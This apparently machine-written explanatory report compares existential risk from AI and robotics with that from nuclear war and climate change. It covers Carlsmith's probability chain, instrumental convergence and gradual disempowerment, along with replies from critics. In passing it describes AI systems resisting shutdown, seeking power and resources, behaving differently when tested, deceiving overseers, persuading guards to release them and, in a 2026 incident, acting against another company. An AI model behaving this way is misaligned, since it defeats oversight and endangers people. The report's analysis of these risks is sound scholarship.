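# Whether AI and robotics threaten human existence more than nuclear war or climate change

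## What a threat to human existence is, and how AI and robots came to be counted as one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as translating, diagnosing or planning. Robotics is the building of machines that sense their surroundings and act on them. Since the late 1950s, some scientists and philosophers have warned that advances in these fields could drive humans extinct or leave them without control over their future, and some now rank that danger above nuclear war and climate change. Others reject the ranking because nuclear warheads exist today and the planet is already warming, while a machine takeover is still conjecture. Still others think the dangers worsen one another too much to be judged separately.

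People use "threat to human existence" for three different outcomes, which causes part of the disagreement. Extinction is the death of every human being. A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's people within a few years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose control of their future, as they might if machines ran every government and army and nobody could switch them off. In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the deaths from Covid at more than 25 million, which is roughly a third of one percent of humanity and far below the threshold for a global catastrophe.

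### Existential risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorted dangers in *Existential Risks* (2002) by scope (one person, a locality, the whole world) and by intensity. People can recover from or cope with an endurable harm, while a terminal one kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept this definition but specified that the extinction has to be premature and the lost potential has to be for desirable development.

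The second half of that definition is important for AI because it includes a world where nobody dies but machines make every important decision from then on. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, contrasts Bostrom's wording with the narrower wording of a research centre at Cambridge, for which an existential risk "threatens the existence of our entire species". That wording excludes disempowerment without deaths. But Bostrom's covers intelligent life from Earth rather than human beings, so if a thriving civilisation of machines replaced us, that might not count as a catastrophe. To avoid both problems, this report uses "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become.

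"Nuclear war" and "climate change" also each cover a range of events, only some of which might count as threats to human existence. Bostrom thought an all-out war between the United States and Russia might qualify, but not a smaller nuclear war between India and Pakistan, because humanity would eventually recover. He classed moderate warming as endurable and counted only a runaway greenhouse effect, like the one that may have happened on Venus, as an existential risk.

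The risks from AI divide in much the same way. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue for a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, although they think humanity could probably survive most of the harms AI might bring, including economic upheaval, cyberattacks, new biological weapons and police states with total surveillance. They treat AI capable of permanently disempowering people separately because they think it would plausibly cause human extinction, either to remove competitors or as a side effect of pursuing goals that did not include human survival.

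### The arithmetic of a century

A yearly chance looks smaller than it is. If an event has probability p in any one year, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through a hundred such years in a row is (1 − p)^100. The chance that it happens at least once in the century is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^100

A risk of 1% a year comes to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, over a century. At 0.1% a year it comes to about 9.5%, and at 0.01% about 1%. Adding up the yearly risks would be wrong, since a hundred years at 1% would then give certainty.

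The formula holds only if p stays the same and the outcome in one year does not affect the next. If p changes, for example because of a treaty or a new weapon, the correct method is to multiply together each year's chance of escape. A constant rate suits AI badly because the chance of a takeover by machines that nobody has yet built is near zero this year, but could climb steeply as the machines improve, then fall if engineers learned to control them. A single figure for the whole century makes more sense for AI than a yearly rate.

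The risk of extinction is the chance that an event happens multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Neither calculation above gives this risk. Including the second factor can reverse a ranking of dangers, and the figures below are invented to show how.

| Invented threat | Chance of a global catastrophe this century | Chance that the catastrophe kills everyone | Chance of extinction this century |
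|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.06% |
| B | 20% | 1 in 100 | 0.2% |
| C | 5% | 1 in 5 | 1% |

Threat A ranks first as a cause of mass death and third as a cause of extinction. A health ministry would worry about A, while someone who cared above all about the survival of the species would worry about C. They could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which threat is "greater". Disempowerment would need its own column because it could happen without a global catastrophe first.

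Among real threats, the two factors differ most for nuclear war. Ord judges that the chance of a war rose after Russia invaded Ukraine. Yet he had not rated the existential risk higher, partly because he knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could end civilisation for good. He also expects the arsenals to grow. Bostrom sets a lower bar, arguing that nuclear war poses an existential risk as long as nobody can be sure it would leave survivors.

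Bostrom treats the chance of a catastrophe as a judgement based on the evidence available at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, since people have to act on what they know. Human extinction has never happened, so its probability cannot be calculated from past cases, and any estimate is also a judgement from the available evidence.

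### What AI adds and what robots add

AI does the deciding and planning, and robotics provides the means to act on the physical world by lifting, building, repairing or shooting. Bostrom's example involves both. Someone asks a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any person, to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The fault is in the goal, but the machine could not carry it out without equipment that can take planets apart. Bostrom simply assumes that a sufficiently intelligent machine would gain that power.

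An AI could carry out a plan without a robot. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* (2026), report the worry that companies will connect AI to power grids, stock markets and military weapons. A robot could also do enormous harm with very little intelligence. Bostrom's list of possible causes of extinction started with the deliberate misuse of bacterium-sized robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves.

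### From *R.U.R.* to the statement of 2023

The Czech writer Karel Čapek put a robot revolt on stage before anyone had built an electronic computer. His play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers out of synthetic living matter, and the workers rise up and kill every human being but one. The idea's origin in drama is a reason for some care. Bostrom suspected that people have a "good-story bias" because they take much of their sense of the future from films and novels, and so probably overrate the dangers that make a good plot. He noted that they may also underrate the possibility of sudden extinction, because it makes for a poor film.

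I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, offered an argument rather than a story. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he argued that once people have a machine good enough at design, they can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. The result could be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

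Later writers quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which he wrote in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, this machine could design better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Good had no doubt that the explosion would happen, but his argument also requires the machines' ability to find improvements to grow at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them.

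Good supported building such a machine, and he opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building it early. In the abstract, he also guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which was a good guess, since today's leading systems are artificial neural networks.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, extended the idea of intelligent machines to robots. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected robots to overtake people and eventually succeed them, which he largely welcomed because he regarded the robots as our descendants. Measured by human deaths, the extinction of the species would be almost the worst possible outcome, but under Bostrom's definition it might not be a disaster if a flourishing robot civilisation survived.

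Bill Joy read much the same forecast as a warning. Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems when *Wired* magazine printed his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. He held that genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics were more dangerous than the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. In a reply, Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, identified Joy's two reasons, that the new technologies are "more accessible" and "self-replicating". They are more accessible because, as The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) explained, they do not require massive research facilities, whereas a nuclear bomb needs rare materials and the resources of a state. Joy feared self-replication more, because a bomb explodes once, but a machine or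 microbe that copies itself can go on spreading from a single release. In the worst case, known as "grey goo", the copies consume the biosphere.

The Register recommended Bill Joy's essay but doubted its warning about robots, citing the "relative failure of artificial intelligence". The fullest reply came from Brown and Duguid (2000), two researchers with ties to Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they accused Joy of overlooking the role of people. Enthusiasts in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and non-proliferation treaties prevented it. Brown and Duguid wrote that futurologists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. They accepted that a warning can help prevent what it predicts, and thought Joy's might.

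About robots in particular, they argued that machines could not learn in any significant way and so would lack common sense for a long time. That argument is now much weaker, because the behaviour of modern AI, as Scher and colleagues describe it, emerges from automated training rather than from code engineers write by hand. The argument about society remains stronger, and it applies to all three dangers, since protest and regulation can change the odds of each.

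Two years after Joy's essay, Bostrom listed the ways intelligent life might go extinct, roughly in order of probability. Nuclear holocaust came second, behind the misuse of nanotechnology. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, and runaway warming came last of eleven. He offered the order as a basis for discussion, not a firm claim, but it shows that a founder of the field at first ranked AI below nuclear war. Superintelligence also appeared on a separate list, of futures in which a machine with faulty goals takes over and achieves only a small part of what was possible.

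Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, brought the subject to a wider public in *Our Final Century* (2003), where he gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to 2100. He was worried about the collapse of civilisation, which is much more likely than extinction. In 2012 Rees founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose narrower definition appears above, with the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

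The fear is older than the technology that now provokes it, and critics cite its age as a reason to doubt it. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and was at Oxford when many of these ideas took shape there, told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers "interpret all events in light of this story". This is a fair warning about how people read new evidence, but the age of Good's reasoning has no bearing on whether it is correct.

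Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, joined the public debate in 2023, having just left Google's parent company, Alphabet, to talk freely about the risks. In an interview that May, he compared the danger of AI directly with that of climate change. Reuters (2023) published the interview as *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent' than climate change*, but his remark was weaker than the headline. In the fuller quotation printed by Fortune (2023), Hinton said that he "wouldn't like to devalue climate change", called it a huge risk too, and added that AI "might end up being more urgent". Urgency concerns how soon people must act, so a person could agree with everything he said and still expect climate change to kill more people.

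Later the same month, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that hundreds of prominent people signed. They called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in Scher and colleagues). The statement mentions extinction only for AI. "Societal-scale" is a looser standard, which a nuclear war could meet while leaving billions of people alive. The signatories listed AI alongside nuclear war without ranking them, and they did not mention climate change.

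## The case that AI is the greatest danger of the century

Some researchers rank AI as a greater danger than nuclear war, a comparison the 2023 signatories did not make. These researchers need not think a machine takeover is more likely than a nuclear war, because much of their case depends on whether people who survived the start of each catastrophe could stay alive and rebuild.

### An opponent that adapts

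A capable AI whose goals conflicted with ours could respond to what its victims did, which fallout and rising seas cannot do. If a few thousand people survived a nuclear war on a remote island, the fallout would not search for them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes this contrast in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread or outthinking the people who want to contain it. A capable AI with conflicting goals would be doing both. It could anticipate the survivors' plans, find their shelters and supplies, and block each escape route they discovered. Germs, computer viruses and Joy's grey goo are more like AI than fallout is, because they copy themselves, but Carlsmith points out that they cannot plan.

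Wars also involve intelligent opponents, but those opponents are people, who need food and a habitable climate themselves, and fear of retaliation restrains them. Carlsmith suggests that an AI might have no "return address" for a counterattack, keep backup copies of itself, and survive conditions that would kill any human. He also sees advantages for humans, since the world's infrastructure suits them.

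The argument gives a reason people might not recover from losing to such an opponent, but it doesn't show that the contest would ever start. It also doesn't show that an AI would kill everyone if it won, because once secure it might have no reason to hunt down scattered survivors who could no longer threaten it. The usual answer is that extinction could be a side effect, as in Bostrom's example of the machine that takes the solar system apart to do mathematics. Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants whose hill is about to be flooded for a hydroelectric project.

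### From capable systems to a lost contest

Bostrom set out the reasoning at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Human Compatible* (2019). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, stated their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) restates the reasoning and draws on all three books.

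The argument starts from the expectation that companies and governments will build very capable AI systems, because each expects to gain from having them and fears that a rival will build them first. Carlsmith considers systems that can make plans, understand what power would allow them to do, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems need not be superintelligent. AIs of roughly human ability might also be dangerous if there were enough of them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, imagine millions of them running large parts of the economy and the armed forces. Somebody is more likely to build these less capable systems than a superintelligence, but, as Carlsmith concedes, it is less certain that they could defeat humanity.

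Developers need to know what goals their systems have, but at present they cannot check. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, they reward a system for behaviour they like. The rewards are a stand-in for what people want, and Rendall and colleagues stress that trainers see what a system does but not why. An assistant that aims to help customers and one that aims to collect high ratings might behave identically for months, until the second finds a dishonest way to raise its ratings. Tests offer limited reassurance, since today's leading systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour. None of this requires consciousness, because a "goal" here is just whatever outcome a system's plans tend to bring about.

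It might seem that a wrong goal would usually be harmless, as most goals have nothing to do with ruling the world. The reply is an idea called instrumental convergence: very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful. Bostrom, building on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, listed five. An agent is more likely to achieve nearly any aim if it

- continues to exist,
- keeps its present aim,
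- becomes more capable,
- develops better technology, and
- acquires more resources.

Russell points out that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so a machine built only to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but gave no reward for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers then learned to use a ramp to get over the barricade, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room. Controlling resources had become useful to both teams, although it was neither team's goal. But the simulated world was very simple,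 and Carlsmith questions how much planning the AIs were doing.

He also limits instrumental convergence to certain kinds of systems. Suppose an AI that runs an electrical grid has a faulty goal and cuts off one of two towns during storms. People there might die, but the system isn't trying to gain power or resist correction, so engineers can repair it. The danger comes from systems that plan, understand the value of power, and pursue faulty goals for long enough, and with enough freedom, that seizing power is worth the risk of getting caught. The section "Whether advanced AI would act against people" covers whether real systems will meet those conditions.

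The final step in the argument is that people would lose to a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could not simply switch it off, because it would foresee the attempt and could spread copies of itself, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems for bargaining power. They compare expecting to control such a machine against its will to expecting small children to control an adult. In an AFP interview published in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, Russell said that chimpanzees could not explain how humans might wipe them out, and that people are in the same position with a superintelligence.

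Believers can make this comparison without describing exactly how an AI would attack, which makes the claim hard to refute but also hard to support with evidence. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Humans will also shape the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees had no control over how humans evolved. And a system that outperforms any single expert may still be weaker than a whole society with its own AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to be defeated if a superintelligence is built. Rendall and colleagues accept most of the same steps in the argument but do not consider defeat certain.

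### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step toward an existential catastrophe by 2070, in which AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone, whether or not it kills them. He estimated each probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened, so he could multiply them to get the probability of the catastrophe.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps hold | Running product |
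|---|---|---|
| Building capable, planning, strategically aware AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that still looks worth deploying | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
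| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two lowest figures reflect his main doubts. He was unsure that safe systems would be so much harder to make, partly because ordinary testing should expose many dangerous ones before release. He also thought defeating the whole species would be much harder than causing a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Governments might ban or recall the systems after the first disaster.

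Halving any two of the six figures divides the estimate by four. If the chance that making AI safe is so difficult and the chance that a disaster grows into total defeat are each 20% instead of 40%, the estimated risk falls from 5.1% to about 1.3%. If both are 80%, it rises to about 21%. Two readers who accept the argument's structure can therefore differ sixteenfold in their estimates because of two judgements that nobody can yet measure. When Carlsmith tested low and high inputs, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

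In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI could not explain the whole increase within the six steps, because the last four would multiply to only 9.9% even if the first two were certain. He must have become more worried about one of those four or given more weight to routes outside the list.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, as Carlsmith does, may give too low an answer. A catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps failed, for instance if a less capable kind of AI than he describes seized power, so Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound. People also hesitate to call anything more than 90% likely. Six steps at 90% give only 53%, and ten give 35%, so anyone can make a risk look smaller by dividing the scenario into more steps. When people judge the later steps, they may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier ones have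 happened. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of deliberate damage, the safeguards would evidently be failing, and people should expect a higher chance of something worse. Yudkowsky calls this family of errors the "multiple stage fallacy".

The objection is fair, but it does not lead to a better estimate. Some outcomes do depend on many things going wrong, and Carlsmith notes that a single overall guess can hide that. He rewrote the argument with fewer steps, and again in terms of things going well. He kept his probabilities consistent across the versions but doubted that this removed the bias.

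Cappelen and colleagues start from survival instead. They argue that humanity survives if at least one of four things happens: scientific obstacles prevent powerful AI, the world bans the research, powerful AIs turn out to have goals that spare us, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. They conclude that anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably confident in these defences. But an optimist needs less confidence than that suggests. If each defence has a 68% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is only about 1%. The approach is still useful because it makes optimists say which defence they expect to work. Its unusual definition of doom covers thousands of years and includes near-extinction and the loss of meaningful personal choice, but excludes AI rule that allows people a good deal of freedom in private life.

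The number of developers adds to the risk. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at general AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each had an independent 99% chance of never losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that all 72 succeeded would be only about 48%. This calculation is deliberately crude, since few of those projects could afford a leading model, their failures would not be independent, and one escape would not necessarily cause human extinction. But it shows why a person can trust every individual laboratory and still worry about the combined risk.

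Carlsmith estimated only the danger from AI, so his figure alone can't show whether AI is the greatest threat. AI would rank first if the existential risks from nuclear war and climate change were each well below 5%. Toby Ord, for example, had put each at about one in a thousand over the century, which is lower than even the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

### Losing control without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its future without a machine attacking anyone. According to the paper, institutions serve people largely because they depend on them. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what firms sell. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national output and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, companies that kept human staff and managers would lose to companies that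 did not, and the money would stop flowing mainly to households.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, and rulers have to worry that the police will refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated police and surveillance would have even less reason to listen to them. In culture, a belief that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep producing and spreading such a belief without human followers.

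"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that the obvious remedy, using one institution to correct another, would backfire. Suppose a state taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. People could eat, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies would meanwhile spend their growing wealth on lobbying for more automation. People as a whole could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so the paper argues that solving the technical problem of AI's goals would not be enough.

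The case based on gradual disempowerment doesn't assume an adversary that adapts to human resistance, so it resembles climate change more than a robot revolt. In both, many people make choices that are sensible for each of them but together produce something almost nobody wants. Unlike climate change, however, gradual disempowerment also removes people's means of correcting the problem, which are their votes and their ability to strike or rebel.

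It is much less clear whether this would also kill people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay prosperous through shares or state payments but lose their influence. In the harsher outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities cost too much, and markets stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this "could plausibly lead to human extinction". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar path, in which AI displaces workers and people can no longer afford to survive.

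Mass hunger could amount to a global catastrophe, but it would lead to extinction only under further conditions. Every government, owner and charity with resources to spare would have to let people starve. Machines would also have to take or ruin nearly all the usable land, or some people could go on growing their own food. Finally, the economy would have to run without manual labour, since those running it would have a reason to keep people alive if they still needed them to mine, build and repair things. Kulveit and colleagues compare the people of such a future to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they cannot understand. Cattle are in no danger of extinction because farmers have a use for them, a protection people might lack if the economy no longer needed their labour.

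The gradual scenarios also assume that the loss of control would be permanent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technical progress while people lose their place in society. Ruined consumers, angry voters or a collapsing government might well interrupt that progress. The case therefore gives a reasonably strong account of how people could lose control, but a weaker one of how they could die out. A permanent loss of control could still be an existential catastrophe.

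### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. "No other human activity poses this level of danger", he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and said that those building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts drew more than 170 million views within days, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026). Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who regards predictions of imminent extinction as irresponsible, feared the start of a movement to halt AI research.

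Evan Hubinger, a safety executive who remained at Anthropic, backed the warning and put the risk at more than 10% over the next decade. His claim is much bolder than Carlsmith's similar revised figure, which covered the period to 2070 and included disempowerment without deaths, because Hubinger was writing about AI that "could kill all humans". Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific" and that the situation is still controllable.

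Coxon could observe at first hand why the companies keep developing AI. He says they are in a race, and that Anthropic believes it must build the technology itself because nobody else will act responsibly. His account is direct evidence about incentives, the second of Carlsmith's steps. It is much weaker evidence about whether a future machine would try to kill people or could kill them all, since nobody inside or outside the companies has seen such a machine.

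Some sceptics suspect the warnings are a sales pitch, because both firms expect to sell shares to the public and a frightening product sounds powerful. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, since he had resigned and was attacking his former employers. Selection is a more serious worry, because people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety and then work with colleagues who agree with them. Carlsmith admitted that this was true of him and his friends, and that he could not fully correct for it.

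Russell, who has warned about superintelligence for years, told AFP that he fears extinction from future AI systems, not current ones. He thinks the greater risk over the next year or two is people misusing AI, for example in a terrorist attack.

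## The case that AI risk is overstated and nuclear war and climate change matter more

Yann LeCun considers any estimate of the chance of AI doom a wild guess, but Axios quotes him as saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and was chief AI scientist at Meta before he founded AMI Labs. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded".

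Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, compared an AI that escapes and kills millions with a virus that does the same. "It is no contest," he told Broad and Metz. "The worry is the virus." His comparison concerns millions of deaths rather than extinction, and it does not include nuclear war or climate change.

LeCun and Etzioni think the risk is small or remote. Other critics of the extinction warnings think AI is dangerous in ways that fall short of extinction. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, writes that AI already causes harm and carries many real risks, but that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse. He was answering a claim about 2030, so his argument doesn't imply that the risk is low for the whole century. *The three main doctrines on the future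 of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "replacement doctrine" for the view that AI will take over much human work without ending civilisation. People who hold this view range from highly optimistic to pessimistic, and a pessimist among them could want strict laws on AI and still worry more about nuclear war.

### Existing dangers and an untested chain

The United States dropped two nuclear weapons on cities in 1945. The planet is warming, and scientists know how greenhouse gases trap heat. Extinction by AI, by contrast, would require events that nobody has seen. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, traces two prominent warnings of 2025, including Yudkowsky and Soares' book, to the sequence that Good and Bostrom described: an intelligence explosion, then superintelligence, then a machine whose goals differ from ours in a way that kills us.

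*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes this contrast more precise. They call a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero and further research could settle the matter, and they put catastrophic misalignment in this category. The asteroid YR4 is another example. Early in 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled whether it was on course. But if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, more observation probably won't resolve the uncertainty, because the outcome depends on events that nobody can foresee.

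That distinction concerns the kind of uncertainty, not the size of the risk, and it covers nuclear war itself rather than human extinction through nuclear war. Research on soot, crops and survivors might show whether any nuclear war could kill everyone, so nuclear extinction is also speculative by the essay's own definition. So is extinction through warming. The argument from known mechanisms is therefore strong for global catastrophe, since the weapons that could cause one are already in place, but much weaker for extinction, which nobody has observed from any of the three causes.

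This case is weakest for climate change. Broad and Metz report that Ord, in his recent review, judged the danger of a climate catastrophe to be falling. The better reason to put climate change first is that it is already doing damage, whereas an AI takeover may never happen.

Familiarity may also distort how people rank these risks. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people "tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". After eighty years, people are used to nuclear weapons, which could explain why the public might worry too much about AI or too little about warheads. But this doesn't establish how large either danger is.

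### Intelligence, power and slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the concern should be power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that intelligence alone doesn't provide it. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better tools and knowledge. They see AI as another of those tools. A machine would therefore have to compete with groups of people who have AI of their own, which is a problem for Russell's comparison with chimpanzees.

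The two authors expect AI's capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, but they think people will decide how much power to hand over, and that organisations do this slowly. One of their examples is a tool the software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions were partly based on a diagnosis the doctor had already made. Hospitals that have seen such failures have good reason to be careful with the next system.

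People adopt new technology slowly even where mistakes do little harm. Electric dynamos did little to raise measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers before they saw much benefit from electricity. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

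This suggests an answer to Bostrom's example of a machine with a faulty goal. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a system's internals, use other AIs to monitor it, and limit its access to what each task requires.

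*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it an ordinary technology. The evidence about hospitals and factories also leaves out the adopters who matter most to the risk. AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it, and the danger depends on the least careful user rather than the average one.

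A system may also reach places where nobody has adopted it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, acted against Hugging Face, another AI company. According to El Destape's *Está delirando* (2026), LeCun blames people for the incident, saying that OpenAI ran the agents in a poorly isolated environment and that the agents did what their designers had built them to do. He may be right about the cause, but the incident counts against the idea that AI gains power only as cautious institutions grant it, because Hugging Face had granted nothing. The events of 2026 have weakened the adoption argument for anything an AI can do through a computer, but much less so where progress depends on rebuilding factories or satisfying medical regulators.

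Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not clearly beat trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second matters for control because an AI that could persuade anyone to do anything could persuade its guards to let it out. An AI would refute this prediction by persuading security staff to hand over their passwords, but not by raising more money for charity than professional fundraisers, since people often give willingly.

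The essay excludes military AI, which is a serious gap in a comparison with nuclear war. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) cites RAND researchers who think that current safeguards stop AI from causing a nuclear launch, but that this could change if armed forces build AI into launch decisions.

### Diminishing returns

Slow adoption would offer little protection if AI became vastly more capable within months. Thorstad (2024) disputes that possibility in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The hypothesis is essentially Good's intelligence explosion, and its defenders usually envision a machine at least a hundred or a thousand times more intelligent than people. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

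In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. By comparison, thousandfold growth would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, or 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years. Thorstad thinks a claim of such rapid growth needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often stops. For example, a famous 1960 model fitted to the accelerating growth of the world's population predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

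Thorstad's main reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept pace only by spending far more. He thinks smarter researchers would face the same difficulty because the problems themselves get harder.

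Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If nine-tenths of a process runs s times faster and the rest cannot speed up, the whole process runs faster by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

The result never exceeds 10, however large s becomes. An AI might write better software in seconds but then wait years for people to build a chip factory or a power station. More computing power also brings diminishing returns. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing produced only linear gains in performance.

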